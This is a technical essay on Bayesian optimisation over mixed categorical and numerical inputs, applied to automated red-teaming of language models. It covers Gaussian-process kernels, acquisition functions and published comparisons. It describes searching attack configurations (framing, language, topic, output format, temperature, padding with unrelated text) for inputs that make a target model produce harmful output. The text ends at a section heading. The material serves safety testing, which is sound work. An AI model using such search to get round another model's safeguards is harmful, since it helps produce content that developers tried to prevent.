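# Bayesian optimisation over mixed categorical and continuous spaces for automated red-teaming

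## Red-teaming as a search with a limited number of tests

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before anyone else does. A large language model is a program that generates text in response to text. Its weaknesses are inputs that lead it to produce output its developer has tried to prevent, such as instructions for a crime or abuse aimed at the user. People first looked for such inputs by hand. In automated red-teaming, a program sends the inputs, scores the responses and decides what to try next.

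Bayesian optimisation is a family of methods for making that last decision. It suits functions that are slow or expensive to evaluate and have no usable formula. The method fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses the model's predictions to choose the next input to evaluate. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) dates its use in engineering design to the 1960s. Machine-learning researchers later used it to tune the training of neural networks. A language model under test fits the description well enough, since each call takes time and money and nobody can write down in advance which inputs will make it fail. The difficulty is that Bayesian optimisation was developed for numerical settings, while most of the choices in an attack are categorical.

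### What one test consists of

*Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) treats red-teaming as a black-box problem. The tester sees only the outputs of the target model (the language model under test), not its internal parameters. A judge, which can be a classifier, another language model or a person, scores each response. In this paper the score runs from −1 to 1, and anything above 0 counts as a failure. The tester can query the target only a fixed number of times, called the query budget, and tries to find as many different failures as possible within that limit.

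An attack configuration specifies a value for everything the tester controls. Each attack component, such as the framing of the request or its language, is categorical and takes one value from a list. The other settings are numerical. Ru, Alvi and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian Optimisation over Multiple Continuous and Categorical Inputs*, write such a mixed input as z = (h, x), where h contains the categorical values and x the numerical ones.

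In the running example, a tester has five attack components (framing, language, topic, output format and conversation type) with eight values each, which gives 8⁵ = 32,768 combinations. The tester also adjusts two numerical settings. One is the sampling temperature, which controls how random the target's word choice is. The other is the share of the context (the text given to the target before it responds) that the tester fills with unrelated material. The tester can make 500 calls to the target, which is close to the few hundred evaluations that Frazier gives as typical for Bayesian optimisation.

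The same configuration can get a different score each time, because language models choose their words partly by chance. So a test returns

$$y = f(z) + \varepsilon,$$

where f(z) is the average score over many repetitions and ε is noise. If the judge answers only yes or no, f(z) is the probability of a judged failure, and a single test returns 1 or 0. A configuration that fails three times in ten then gives scores with a standard deviation of 0.46, larger than the quantity the tester wants to measure. Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, dealt with this by running each of 384 attacks 50 times. Fifty repeats bring the standard deviation of the average down to 0.07 at worst, but the bill was 19,200 calls.

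Sampling noise can change the result of a test. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four models, 20 times each, with varying temperatures and random seeds. Depending on the model, the label (refusal, partial compliance or full compliance) changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests. These were small models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, and larger ones may be more consistent.

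Temperature belongs in the configuration because it does more than add noise. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, varied it for two Llama 2 models. The average chance of success on one attempt stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the chance fell for many individual prompts and rose from practically zero for others. A tester who looked only at the average would have dropped temperature from the search.

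The judge adds errors of its own, some of which average out over repeated tests. When Larsen had a judge model label identical responses repeatedly, it contradicted itself on 0.44% of pairs from one target and 3.61% from another. Systematic errors are a bigger problem. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports an audit in which people labelled 6,642 responses that one automatic judge had flagged as harmful, and agreed with the judge on 1,437. On a balanced subset, four other judges performed close to chance, and their accuracy varied with the attack and the target. The sample excludes responses the first judge passed as safe, including plain refusals that any judge would get right, so these figures understate accuracy over all responses. But a red-teaming search collects the flagged responses. The function f that it maximises is therefore the average *judged* score, and repeating tests will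 not make f a measure of harm. This also affects reported success rates, as discussed later.

### Testing everything, or testing at random

Testing every combination in the example fifty times would take 1.6 million calls with both numerical settings fixed. Trying ten values of each numerical setting as well would raise that to 164 million.

Random testing takes less computation, but whether it is good enough depends on how rare failures are, and they are not always rare. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) built tests from a public collection of harmful requests and attack tactics, which allows more than 8 trillion combinations when each test uses two tactics. Combining them at random produced a judged failure in 8.8% of 10,000 tests on Llama-3-70B, probably because the collection consists of tactics that people had already tried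 on language models. An adaptive search over the same material, with a small neural network as its statistical model, raised the rate to 45.0%.

Anthropic reports high harmless-response rates for Claude Opus 5 on plain harmful requests made in a single turn. The remaining failures can still add up. At a reported 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day, the figure Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, a behaviour with probability one in a million would occur thousands of times daily. They estimate that measuring a probability of around one in 100,000 by plain sampling takes on the order of a million responses. A search can look for inputs with a higher probability of failure, though it cannot change that probability for a given input. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call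 this an input's elicitation probability. They found that the largest value in a sample, which matters more here than the average, scales predictably with the number of inputs tried.

Suppose the target fails whenever one particular framing, language and output format occur together, and never otherwise. Topic and conversation type do not matter, so 64 combinations fail, or one in 512. The probability that all 500 random tests miss them is (511/512)⁵⁰⁰, about 38%. Even after a test finds a failure, the next test still has a one in 512 chance of doing so, because random testing does not use earlier results.

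A tester could instead change one component at a time after the first failure. The failing combination has 5 × 7 = 35 neighbours, and the 14 that change only the topic or the conversation type also fail. The hit rate therefore rises from 0.2% to 40%, and testing the other 21 neighbours shows which three components matter. This gain depends entirely on similar configurations getting similar scores. Until the first hit, every score is 0, so this tester does no better than one who chooses at random. A graded score can help if near-failures score higher than flat refusals.

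### The Gaussian process

Bayesian optimisation needs to express that assumption of similarity mathematically, usually with a Gaussian process. This is a probability distribution over functions that gives the scores of any finite set of configurations a joint normal distribution. It is defined by a mean function and a kernel. The mean function, often a constant m, is the score the tester expects before any test. The kernel k(z, z′) is the covariance between the scores at z and z′, which describes how strongly the tester expects them to vary together.

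For numerical settings a common kernel is

$$k(x,x') = v\,\exp\!\Big(-\sum_i \frac{(x_i-x_i')^2}{2\ell_i^2}\Big).$$

Here v is the variance of the scores around m, and the length scale ℓᵢ sets how much setting i must change before the scores become unrelated. If temperature has a length scale of 0.3 and the other settings are equal, the scores at temperatures 0.7 and 0.8 have a correlation of 0.95, which falls to 0.01 for temperatures 0.1 and 1.0.

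After n tests with scores y₁, …, yₙ, the rules for conditioning a normal distribution give a prediction for every untested configuration. Frazier derives it for tests without noise; *Bayesian Optimization with Inexact Acquisition* (2025) has the noisy version that red-teaming needs. With a constant mean m and noise variance τ², the posterior mean and variance are

$$\mu_n(z) = m + k_n(z)^{\top}(K_n+\tau^2 I)^{-1}(y-m\mathbf{1}),$$

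$$s_n^2(z) = k(z,z) - k_n(z)^{\top}(K_n+\tau^2 I)^{-1}k_n(z).$$

The vector kₙ(z) holds the covariances between z and each tested configuration, and the matrix Kₙ holds the covariances among the tested configurations. I is the identity matrix, and **1** is a column of ones.

For example, suppose the variance v is 1, the noise variance is 0.25, and the correlation between a tested and an untested configuration is 0.8. If the test scores 0.5 above the mean, the prediction for the untested configuration rises by 0.8 / 1.25 × 0.5 = 0.32, and its variance falls from 1 to 1 − 0.64 / 1.25 ≈ 0.49. If the correlation were 0, neither the prediction nor its variance would change. A test affects predictions for other configurations only through the kernel, so a wrong kernel will lead to wrong conclusions about them.

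The variance formula does not contain the scores, so a tester can calculate before running a test how much it would reduce the uncertainty. This helps in choosing a batch, which is a set of configurations to test in parallel.

The standard way to set the kernel's parameters (v, the length scales, the noise variance) is maximum likelihood, which picks the values under which the observed scores are most probable. Frazier notes that this sometimes gives unreasonable values, and that a prior distribution over the parameters can help prevent this. The usual noise model also fits yes-or-no scores poorly. According to Frazier, nearly all work in the field assumes independent normal noise with constant variance, but a yes-or-no score with failure probability p has variance p(1 − p), which changes from one configuration to the next. The predicted mean can also fall below 0 or rise above 1. Averaging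 repeated tests reduces the problem but uses up more of the limited number of tests.

### The loop

The tester uses the first calls, say 50 of the 500, to test configurations drawn at random. In the running example, each of the 40 component values then appears about six times, while a given pair of values, such as one framing with one language, appears 0.8 times on average. The early data therefore contain some evidence about single components and hardly any about combinations.

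From there the procedure repeats four steps until the budget runs out:

1. Fit the Gaussian process to all scores so far, including the kernel's parameters.
2. Compute the predicted mean and variance for the candidate configurations, and combine the two into a single value for each candidate. The formula that does this is the acquisition function.
3. Send the candidate with the highest value to the target model, and let the judge score the response.
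4. Add the configuration and its score to the data.

Inverting the matrix also takes time, on the order of n³ operations, which is trivial for 500 tests. Lee and colleagues worked with budgets of up to 20,000 queries and reduced the computation by fitting the process to a subset of the data.

Standard Bayesian optimisation returns one configuration, either the best one tested or the one with the highest predicted mean. A single result is less useful in red-teaming, because a developer who wants to repair a model needs many different failures. Lee and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from a candidate's value when its text resembles failures the search has already found.

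### Exploration, exploitation and three acquisition functions

Each test can go to a configuration with a high predicted score (exploitation) or to one whose prediction is uncertain and may be far too low (exploration). A search that exploits too much keeps testing near its first discovery, and one that explores too much amounts to random testing. Zymet and colleagues ran their search on Llama-3-70B with two exploration settings. The more exploratory setting produced failures in 15.5% of tests, compared with 45.0% for the more exploitative one. The higher rate doesn't make exploitation the better choice, because a search can raise its success rate by staying close to what it has already found.

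Expected improvement comes from a thought experiment. Let f* be the best score so far. A test at z gains f(z) − f* if that is positive, and nothing otherwise. The acquisition function is the average gain under the Gaussian process:

$$\mathrm{EI}(z) = \Delta\,\Phi\!\Big(\frac{\Delta}{s_n(z)}\Big) + s_n(z)\,\varphi\!\Big(\frac{\Delta}{s_n(z)}\Big), \qquad \Delta = \mu_n(z)-f^*,$$

with Φ and φ the distribution function and density of the standard normal. It rises with the predicted mean and with the uncertainty, so it explores without a dial to set. Noise causes trouble, because the best observed score may be a lucky draw; a common substitute for f* is the highest posterior mean among the tested configurations. Lee and colleagues change f* for a different reason. They cap the observed scores at the failure threshold when computing it, so that a new failure need not be more severe than the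 worst one on record to be worth finding.

The upper confidence bound is simpler:

$$\mathrm{UCB}(z) = \mu_n(z) + \beta\,s_n(z).$$

The upper confidence bound ranks each candidate by an optimistic guess at its score. The weight β > 0 sets the degree of optimism. When β is near 0, the rule only exploits, and when β is large, it picks the candidates with the greatest uncertainty. Zhang, John and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Optimization for Mixed-Variable Problems in the Natural Sciences*, describe a common view among practitioners that expected improvement favours exploitation, while the upper confidence bound, with a suitable β, favours exploration.

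Thompson sampling replaces the formula with a random draw. The tester draws one whole function from the posterior distribution and tests the configuration where that function is highest, so a configuration's chance of selection equals the current probability that it is the best. This produces exploration because uncertain configurations sometimes have the highest value in a draw, and the exploration fades as the uncertainty shrinks. *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2013) uses upper confidence bounds, the basis of the previous method, to derive performance guarantees for Thompson sampling. A draw requires the covariances between all candidates. For the 32,768 combinations at a single setting of the two numbers, these form a matrix of more than a billion entries, so in practice the tester draws over a smaller set of candidates.

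The rules can rank the same two candidates differently. Suppose the best score so far is 0.30. Candidate A has a predicted mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and candidate B has a predicted mean of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.20.

| Rule | Candidate A | Candidate B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected improvement | 0.020 | 0.026 | B |
| Upper confidence bound, β = 0.5 | 0.325 | 0.25 | A |
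| Upper confidence bound, β = 1 | 0.35 | 0.35 | tie |
| Upper confidence bound, β = 2 | 0.40 | 0.55 | B |
| Thompson sampling (chance of selection, if the two scores are independent) | 77% | 23% | usually A |

### Why categories are awkward

All of this works well for temperature and the share of unrelated text. The five attack components are harder to handle because their values have no order, no distance between them and no gradient.

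Numbering the eight languages from 1 to 8 and treating the number as a setting would place language 4 between languages 3 and 5, so the predictions would depend on the order of the list. One-hot encoding, a popular alternative, removes this false order by replacing each component with eight numbers, one of them 1 and the rest 0. But it increases the number of inputs in the example from seven to 42, and Frazier reports that most successful applications of Bayesian optimisation have at most 20. It also puts every pair of different values at the same distance, so two closely related languages are as far apart as two unrelated ones.

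The missing gradient makes it harder to search for the best candidate. With numerical inputs, a program can climb the slope of the acquisition function, but there is no slope between two framings because nothing exists halfway. A program that climbs through the one-hot space anyway ends up between valid points and has to round to one of them. Ru and colleagues add that the acquisition function has many flat regions in that space. Zhang and colleagues warn of a related fault in methods that place categories in a continuous space: the acquisition value before rounding can exceed the true value afterwards, and in the worst case the search keeps returning to the same configuration. In the running example, a program can avoid these problems by scoring every candidate. Ten levels for each numerical setting give 3.3 million candidates, and computing a prediction for all of them takes little computation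 compared with 500 calls to a large model. This is impractical in spaces with trillions of candidates, and Zymet and colleagues instead score 500 random candidates before each test.

The lack of a distance between categories is a harder problem, because the kernel depends on one. A tester could fit a separate Gaussian process over the numerical settings for every combination of categories, but 500 tests would leave more than 98% of the 32,768 processes with no observations. To learn about one combination from tests of another, the kernel needs an estimate of how strongly their scores are correlated, which the category labels alone do not provide.

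## Kernels that share information across categories

One method, EXP3BO, fits a separate Gaussian process for every combination of categories. When Ru and colleagues ran it for comparison, they started each process with three random tests, so a problem with 15 combinations needs 45 tests before the search can begin. The running example would need 98,304, nearly 200 times the budget. Ru and colleagues left EXP3BO out of their two experiments with five categorical variables, although in one of them each variable had only three values.

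The advantage of separate models is that they assume nothing about how attack components combine, so a surprising score for one combination cannot distort the predictions for another.

With one-hot encoding, testing one category can affect the prediction for another. Ru and colleagues give a formula for the computation needed to search the encoded space as if it were continuous. With ten levels per input, a grid search evaluates 10² points over the two numerical settings for a fixed combination of categories, but 10⁴² points over all 42 inputs of the one-hot version.

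The encoding also limits the predictions, even if the program considers only valid combinations. Carpintero Perez, Da Veiga and Garnier (2025), in *A reproducible comparative study of categorical kernels for Gaussian process regression*, write out the correlation that results when a Gaussian kernel gives each category z its own length scale θ. For two different categories it is

$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2\theta_z^2}\Big)\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2\theta_{z'}^2}\Big) = r_z\, r_{z'}.$$

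With one-hot encoding, each category has a number r between 0 and 1, and the correlation between two categories is the product of their numbers. Suppose languages 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.9, and so do languages 3 and 4. Since no r can exceed 1, all four must be at least 0.9, so languages 1 and 3 must have a correlation of at least 0.81. One-hot encoding therefore cannot represent two pairs of similar languages if the languages in one pair have little in common with those in the other.

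### The overlap kernel

Ru and colleagues propose a kernel that counts agreements. It is part of their method CoCaBO (Continuous and Categorical Bayesian Optimisation), which also has its own way of choosing the next test. For c categorical variables the kernel is

$$k_h(h,h') = \frac{\sigma^2}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c}\mathbb{1}[h_i = h_i'],$$

where the indicator 𝟙 equals 1 if the two configurations have the same value of component i, and 0 otherwise. Two configurations that agree on everything have covariance σ², and two that agree on nothing have covariance 0. In the running example each agreement adds a fifth of σ².

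The formula follows from the Gaussian kernel for numerical settings. As the length scale shrinks towards zero, any two different inputs become uncorrelated, and the kernel becomes the indicator. Ru and colleagues add one such kernel per component and divide by c. Multiplying the indicators instead would give 1 only when all components agree, which amounts to a separate model for every combination.

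A small example shows how the kernel spreads the result of one test to other configurations. The example has two components (c = 2), a variance σ² of 1, a noise variance of 0.1 and a prior mean of 0. The tester runs one test with framing a and language b, and it scores 1. The tested configuration has variance 1, or 1.1 with the noise. If another configuration has covariance k with the tested one, its predicted score is k/1.1 and its variance falls from 1 to 1 − k²/1.1.

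| Configuration | Covariance with the test | Predicted score | Remaining variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a, b), the one tested | 1 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| (a, b′), same framing, other language | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.77 |
| (a′, b′), nothing in common | 0 | 0 | 1 |

By symmetry, the prediction for (a′, b) is also 0.45. One test isn't enough to determine whether the framing or the language caused the high score, so the process attributes half of it to each.

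A second test can separate the effects of framing and language. Suppose the tester keeps the language but changes the framing, and (a′, b) scores 0. The prediction for the original framing with a new language, (a, b′), rises from 0.45 to 0.57, while the prediction for a third, untested framing with language b falls from 0.45 to 0.31. Both changes point to the framing as the cause of the first result. The prediction for (a′, b′) drops to −0.26, even though the tester has seen no score below the mean. This happens because the process attributes part of the first score to language b, so it infers that framing a′ lowered the second score and predicts that a′ will have the same effect with b′.

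That last inference is sound if framing and language contribute separately to the score, as the overlap kernel assumes (proved later). If a′ fails only in combination with b, the inference is wrong.

This assumption lets the kernel make good use of a small number of tests. One test in the running example changes the predictions for all combinations that share at least one component value with it. There are 32,768 − 7⁵ = 15,961 of these, or 49% of the total. Over 500 random tests, each language appears about 62 times, and all of those tests help estimate its contribution.

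Carpintero Perez and colleagues list the kernel of Ru and colleagues among those that are indefinite, which can imply a negative variance for some weighted sum of scores. This is a mistake for the overlap kernel, because each indicator is a valid kernel and a sum of valid kernels is always valid.

### Sharing between different categories

With the overlap kernel, a test in Portuguese with one framing informs the predictions for Portuguese with every other framing. It doesn't inform the predictions for Spanish, because the kernel shares information across contexts but not between categories. Audet, Diouane and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate-based categorical neighborhoods for mixed-variable blackbox optimization*, make the same point about distances that count mismatches. If red is one mismatch away from both green and blue, the distance doesn't show which is more similar to red.

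Failing to share information across categories may be a small loss with eight languages and 500 tests, because the tester gets about 60 scores per language on average. With 200 topics, the same 500 tests would give only two or three scores per topic, so results from related topics would be valuable.

Any kernel for a single categorical variable is a table of covariances with one row and one column for each category. The table must be positive semi-definite, which rules out negative variances. Methods differ in how many entries they estimate from the data.

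The smallest change from the overlap kernel is compound symmetry, which gives every pair of different categories the same covariance. It has two parameters, a variance v and a covariance q. With eight categories the correlation q/v must be greater than −1/7, because eight scores cannot all move in opposite directions. Roustant, Padonou and colleagues (2018), in *Group kernels for Gaussian process metamodels with categorical inputs*, call the equal treatment of all pairs an important limitation when there are many categories. It adds even less when the kernels of several components are summed, as in the overlap kernel. The covariance can then be written as

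$$q + (v-q)\,\mathbb{1}[z=z'],$$

which is an indicator kernel with a smaller variance plus a constant. The constant only expresses uncertainty about the overall mean. Carpintero Perez and colleagues found that several kernels with more elaborate derivations, including one based on diffusion over a graph, reduce to compound symmetry after some rewriting.

Roustant and colleagues' grouped kernels let the user sort the categories into groups, and the covariance between two categories depends only on their groups. In the basic version, a category's score is the sum of a group effect and a deviation from the group, and the deviations within each group add up to zero. Eight languages in three groups need nine parameters if each group has its own variance and within-group covariance, and each pair of groups has its own covariance. If the covariance table for each group meets a mild condition, the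 full table is valid whenever the smaller table of block averages is valid, so for the eight languages it is enough to check a 3 × 3 table.

One test of kernels that group similar categories used a function with 13 categories and one numerical input. The curves for nine of the categories resembled one another, and the other four formed a second group that moved in the opposite direction. The experiment covered 100 different designs, each with 39 training points, three per category. The two-group kernel, with seven parameters, gave the best balance of accuracy and simplicity. A model with a separate correlation for every pair of categories had 90 parameters to estimate from the 39 points, and its estimated correlations were erratic.

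The method depends on choosing the right groups. In another example with ten categories, a two-group model explained 88% of the variation in the test data and a three-group model explained 94%. Roustant and colleagues also applied the method to nuclear waste analysis, where one input was a chemical element with 94 possible values. They trained on 282 points, three per element, and tested on the remaining 4,794. A model with five groups chosen by experts predicted much better than one with a single group. A model that simply ordered the elements by atomic number did better still, which the experts had not expected.

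A red-teamer who groups languages by family could make a similar mistake. If the outcome depends on how much safety training the target received in each language, Spanish may behave more like Japanese than like Galician. Audet and colleagues built a test problem with this difficulty, in which circular and elliptical cross-sections look alike but lead to very different results.

**Latent-variable kernels.** Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2018), in *A Latent Variable Approach to Gaussian Process Modeling*, do not ask the user for groups. They assign each category t a point p(t) in a plane and estimate the positions from the scores, by maximum likelihood. The correlation between two categories is then

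$$\exp\!\big(-\lVert p(t)-p(t')\rVert^2\big),$$

so categories with similar effects end up close together. A variable with m categories has 2m coordinates. Only the distances matter, so the user can fix the first point at the origin and put the second on the horizontal axis. That leaves 2m − 3 numbers to estimate, or 13 for eight languages.

A line would need fewer parameters but cannot represent some simple cases. Suppose three categories all have a correlation of 0.6 with one another. On a line, if the middle point has this correlation with both of its neighbours, the two outer points have a correlation of only 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13. In a plane, the points can form an equilateral triangle. A plane also makes estimation easier, because two points can swap places by moving around each other. On a line they would have to pass through each other, and the covariance matrix becomes singular when they meet.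 Even in a plane, four points cannot all be the same distance apart. In a square with correlations of 0.6 along the sides, the correlations along the diagonals are 0.36.

The argument for two dimensions comes from physics. Two lubricants can only affect a simulated metal-stamping process differently if they differ in viscosity, density or some other numerical property, and a few combinations of those properties usually account for most of the effect. The argument is weaker for language models. The target model also converts a framing or a language into numbers, but there are thousands of them, and two combinations of those numbers may not capture how the framing or language affects the judged score.

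**Learned correlations.** The most flexible option estimates a correlation for every pair of categories. To keep the correlation matrix positive semidefinite, the method represents each category by a vector of length 1 and uses the inner product of two vectors as their correlation. The first vector can be (1, 0, 0, …) and the second (cos θ, sin θ, 0, …), so their correlation is cos θ. Each further vector needs one more angle than the previous one. This hypersphere decomposition therefore requires m(m − 1)/2 angles for m categories, which is 28 for eight languages and 140 in total for all five components of the running example.

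These counts assume that the scores vary equally strongly for all categories. *Efficient global optimization of constrained mixed variable problems* (2018) warns that this assumption can cause considerable errors when categories behave very differently, for example if the target refused nearly everything in one language and responded erratically in another. The paper also describes a version with a separate variance for each category, which raises the number of parameters per component from 28 to 36.

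Deng and Wu (2026), in *A General Framework For Modeling Gaussian Process with Qualitative and Quantitative Factors*, show that these methods all place the categories in a numerical space and apply an ordinary kernel there. One-hot encoding fixes the positions in advance, while the latent-variable method estimates them and applies a Gaussian kernel. The learned-correlation method also estimates them, but uses the inner product as its kernel. Deng and Wu prove that, if the kernels of the separate variables are added or multiplied, the inner product can reproduce any other choice of kernel, given vectors with as many entries as there are categories. A Gaussian kernel cannot reproduce negative inner products, because its values are always positive. A negative correlation would be useful if, for example, one output format led to more failures as the temperature rose and another led to fewer.

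| Kernel for one component | Parameters for eight categories | Correlation between two different categories |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap | none, apart from the shared σ² | always 0 |
| Compound symmetry | 2 | the same for every pair |
| One-hot with a Gaussian kernel | 8 | product of one number per category, always positive |
| Grouped, with three groups | 9 | depends on the groups |
| Latent variables in a plane | 13 | depends on the distance, always positive |
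| Learned correlations | 28 | separate for each pair, can be negative |

Deng and Wu choose among kernels with cross-validation or the Bayesian information criterion. The criterion favours an extra parameter only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than half the logarithm of the number of tests, which is about 3.1 for 500 tests. Replacing the overlap kernel with learned correlations for all five components adds 140 parameters, so it would have to raise the log-likelihood by about 435. After only the first 50 tests, there would be too little data to estimate that many parameters.

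### How the kernels compare

Earlier comparisons of these kernels disagreed, partly because they used different data and estimation settings. Carpintero Perez and colleagues therefore tested 23 kernels on 42 datasets under the same conditions, with 50 independent training samples for each dataset. They measured prediction error relative to that of a model that always predicts the mean. The datasets come from ten test functions, each at several training sizes between 27 and 216 points. The functions have one or two categorical variables, with three to 24 categories each.

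They also varied how much effort went into estimating the parameters. The short setting used the default limits of a standard optimisation program, while the long setting allowed many more steps. Both used 96 starting points because the likelihood can have several peaks.

For the three functions with known groups, the grouped kernels were clearly the best. For the others, the groups had to be estimated by clustering the categories on the mean and standard deviation of each category's scores. On a problem with 12 beam shapes in three true groups, this procedure found the right groups once there were nine training points per shape. Clustering the points from a latent-variable model failed to find them even with 15.

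The ranking on functions without known groups depended on the effort:

- In the long setting, learned correlations did best, contrary to their poor reputation.
- In the short setting, their accuracy fell sharply, and grouped kernels with estimated groups came first.
- The latent-variable kernel was among the better methods in both settings.
- One-hot encoding and compound symmetry were fast but inaccurate.

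On one function with 13 categories and 78 training points, a single fit with learned correlations took 842 seconds in the short setting and 9,620 in the long one. Ru and colleagues refit their kernel every ten tests. On that schedule, the running example would need 45 fits after the initial 50 tests, which would take about 10 hours in the short setting and five days in the long one. Software that computes gradients exactly could reduce these times, since the study approximated the gradients by repeated evaluation.

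Three of the ten functions were copies of others, with two categorical variables merged into one. Keeping the variables separate seemed to give better predictions in all three cases. Merging did the most harm to learned correlations, which need a new parameter for every pair of categories. This supports treating framing, language and topic as separate components, even though a single categorical variable listing every combination would also be valid.

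The study is the most thorough comparison of these kernels, but its conditions were easier than those of red-teaming. The functions had no noise, and every combination of categories appeared at least three times in the training data, while most combinations in the running example have no tests. In particular, the procedure for estimating groups would work less well. With a failure probability of 0.3 and yes-or-no scores, the average score for a language has a standard error of about 0.19 after six tests and 0.06 after 62. The standard deviation would add nothing to the clustering, because the mean determines it for yes-or-no scores.

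### Adding the numerical settings

The kernels above cover only the categorical part h of a configuration. A separate kernel k_x covers the numerical part x, here the temperature and the share of unrelated text. Ru and colleagues use a Matérn kernel for k_x, a relative of the Gaussian kernel that allows rougher functions. The categorical and numerical kernels then have to be combined.

Adding the two kernels models the score as g(h) + u(x), where g depends only on the categories and u only on the numerical settings. If g and u are independent, with kernels k_h and k_x, the covariance between two scores is k_h + k_x. Every combination of categories then has the same curve over temperature, shifted up or down, so a sum cannot represent the opposite effects of temperature that Chouldechova and colleagues found for different prompts.

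Multiplying the kernels allows different curves. For the overlap kernel, the product is

$$k_h(h,h')\,k_x(x,x') = \sum_{i=1}^{c}\mathbb{1}[h_i=h_i']\;\frac{\sigma^2}{c}\,k_x(x,x').$$

This product is the covariance of a score that is the sum of c curves over the numerical settings, one for the value of each component. For example, each language and each framing has its own curve over temperature. The effect of temperature can therefore depend on the categories, but the effect of a framing cannot depend on the language.

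The drawback is that the product is zero whenever two configurations have no category in common. The model then can't use a test of one to predict the result of the other, even at the same temperature. Ru and colleagues point out that this can keep the model from learning in early iterations, when few categories overlap. The severity depends on the problem. In the running example, two random configurations have no category in common with probability (7/8)⁵, or about 51%. A new candidate still shares a category with about 24 of the 50 initial tests, so the model can learn, but it uses only about half of the evidence about temperature.

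CoCaBO uses a mixture of the two:

$$k_z(z,z') = (1-\lambda)\big(k_h(h,h') + k_x(x,x')\big) + \lambda\,k_h(h,h')\,k_x(x,x').$$

The weight λ ranges from 0, which leaves only the sum, to 1, which leaves only the product. For values in between, the score consists of an offset for each category, a shared curve over the numerical settings, and a further curve for each category. When two configurations have no category in common, their covariance is (1 − λ)k_x, so a test can still provide information about the shared curve.

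The table extends the earlier example with two components. A test of (a, b) again scores 1, the noise variance is 0.1, and k_h and k_x both have a variance of 1. "Far" means the numerical settings differ so much that k_x is 0.

| Configuration to predict | Sum (λ = 0) | Mixture (λ = 0.5) | Product (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a, b), same settings | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| (a, b′), same settings | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
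| (a′, b′), same settings | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0 |
| (a, b), far | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0 |
| (a, b′), far | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0 |
| (a′, b′), far | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sum kernel generalises furthest. It raises the prediction for a configuration with different categories by 0.48 just because the temperature is the same. The product kernel raises a prediction only if the configurations share a category and have similar numerical settings.

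λ sets the balance, but it is not the product's share of the total variance. In the example with λ = 0.5, the product accounts for 0.5 of a total of 1.5, or a third. If k_h and k_x each have their own variance, the two variances and λ can give the three terms any relative sizes. Ru and colleagues either fix λ at 0, 0.5 or 1 or estimate it by maximum likelihood along with the other parameters. Based on their optimisation runs, they recommend 0.5 or the estimated value.

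Studies outside red-teaming also advise against relying on the sum alone. In the nuclear example, Roustant and colleagues compared three ways of combining the kernels over 60 random training sets. Sums gave the worst predictions with every kernel for the chemical element. The best results, slightly ahead of the product, came from a combination of the form

$$(1+k_x)(1+k_h) = 1 + k_x + k_h + k_x k_h.$$

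Apart from the constant and an overall scale factor, this is the CoCaBO kernel with λ = 0.5. Roustant and colleagues also applied the same rule among the individual inputs, so their result is better evidence for the general idea of mixing than for this exact formula.

Zhang, John and colleagues compared sums and products of one kernel per input. On 20 variants of a synthetic function, the sum was better at finding the optimum, but the function was itself a sum of one term per input, so the sum kernel matched it exactly. On a chemistry problem with three categorical variables (solvent, base and ligand) and two numerical ones, only one of ten runs with the sum kernel came close to the best yield, and only by the loosest of three criteria. Most of the product kernels did much better. They also found that the sum kernel gave smaller posterior variances for the same predicted means on the synthetic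 function. A search that uses it therefore explores less, which helps when the model is right but makes errors harder to discover when it is wrong.

### A test of the combined kernel

Ru and colleagues compared the predictions of the CoCaBO kernel, with an estimated λ, against those of a Gaussian process with one-hot encoding. They trained each model on 250 random points, tested it on 100, and repeated the comparison 20 times. They scored the models by predictive log-likelihood, which is higher when a model gives more probability to the values that occur. It penalises both inaccurate predictions and false confidence.

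The test functions come from two families. In Func-2C and Func-3C, two or three categorical variables determine which standard functions of two numerical inputs to add together. The Ackley functions are versions of a standard test function with many local optima. They keep one numerical input and replace the others with two to five categorical variables, each with 17 categories that stand for evenly spaced values of the original input. The table gives means, with standard errors in brackets.

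| Function | CoCaBO kernel | One-hot encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Func-2C | 115 (14.1) | 12.4 (10.7) |
| Func-3C | 167 (6.5) | −81.0 (4.7) |
| Ackley-2C | −69.1 (9.5) | −60.4 (5.9) |
| Ackley-3C | −74.9 (3.2) | −107 (23.7) |
| Ackley-4C | −92.0 (6.3) | −102 (7.9) |
| Ackley-5C | −114 (8.3) | −120 (10.3) |

Ru and colleagues conclude that their kernel predicts consistently better, especially as the number of categorical variables grows. The table only partly supports this, because only the two Func results clearly favour the CoCaBO kernel. One-hot encoding did better on Ackley-2C, though by less than one standard error of the difference. The CoCaBO kernel did better on the other three Ackley functions, but never by more than about 1.3 standard errors, and its lead shrank from 32 to 6 as the number of categorical variables rose from three to five.

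The reason is probably how the Func functions are built. The value of each categorical variable selects a function of the numerical inputs, and the score is the sum of the selected functions. The product term of the CoCaBO kernel describes this form. However, three of the five values of the second variable select the same function, which a model with the overlap kernel has to learn three times and one with a grouped kernel could learn once.

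The Ackley function is not additive, so the effect of one category depends on the others. Two categorical variables give only 289 combinations, and 250 random training points cover about 58% of them. One-hot encoding multiplies its correlations across variables, so a training point that matches a candidate on both variables affects the prediction much more than one that matches on a single variable. That may explain why one-hot encoding did slightly better on Ackley-2C. Five variables give 1.4 million combinations, so a training point almost never matches a candidate on all five.

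## Choosing the next test and the next batch

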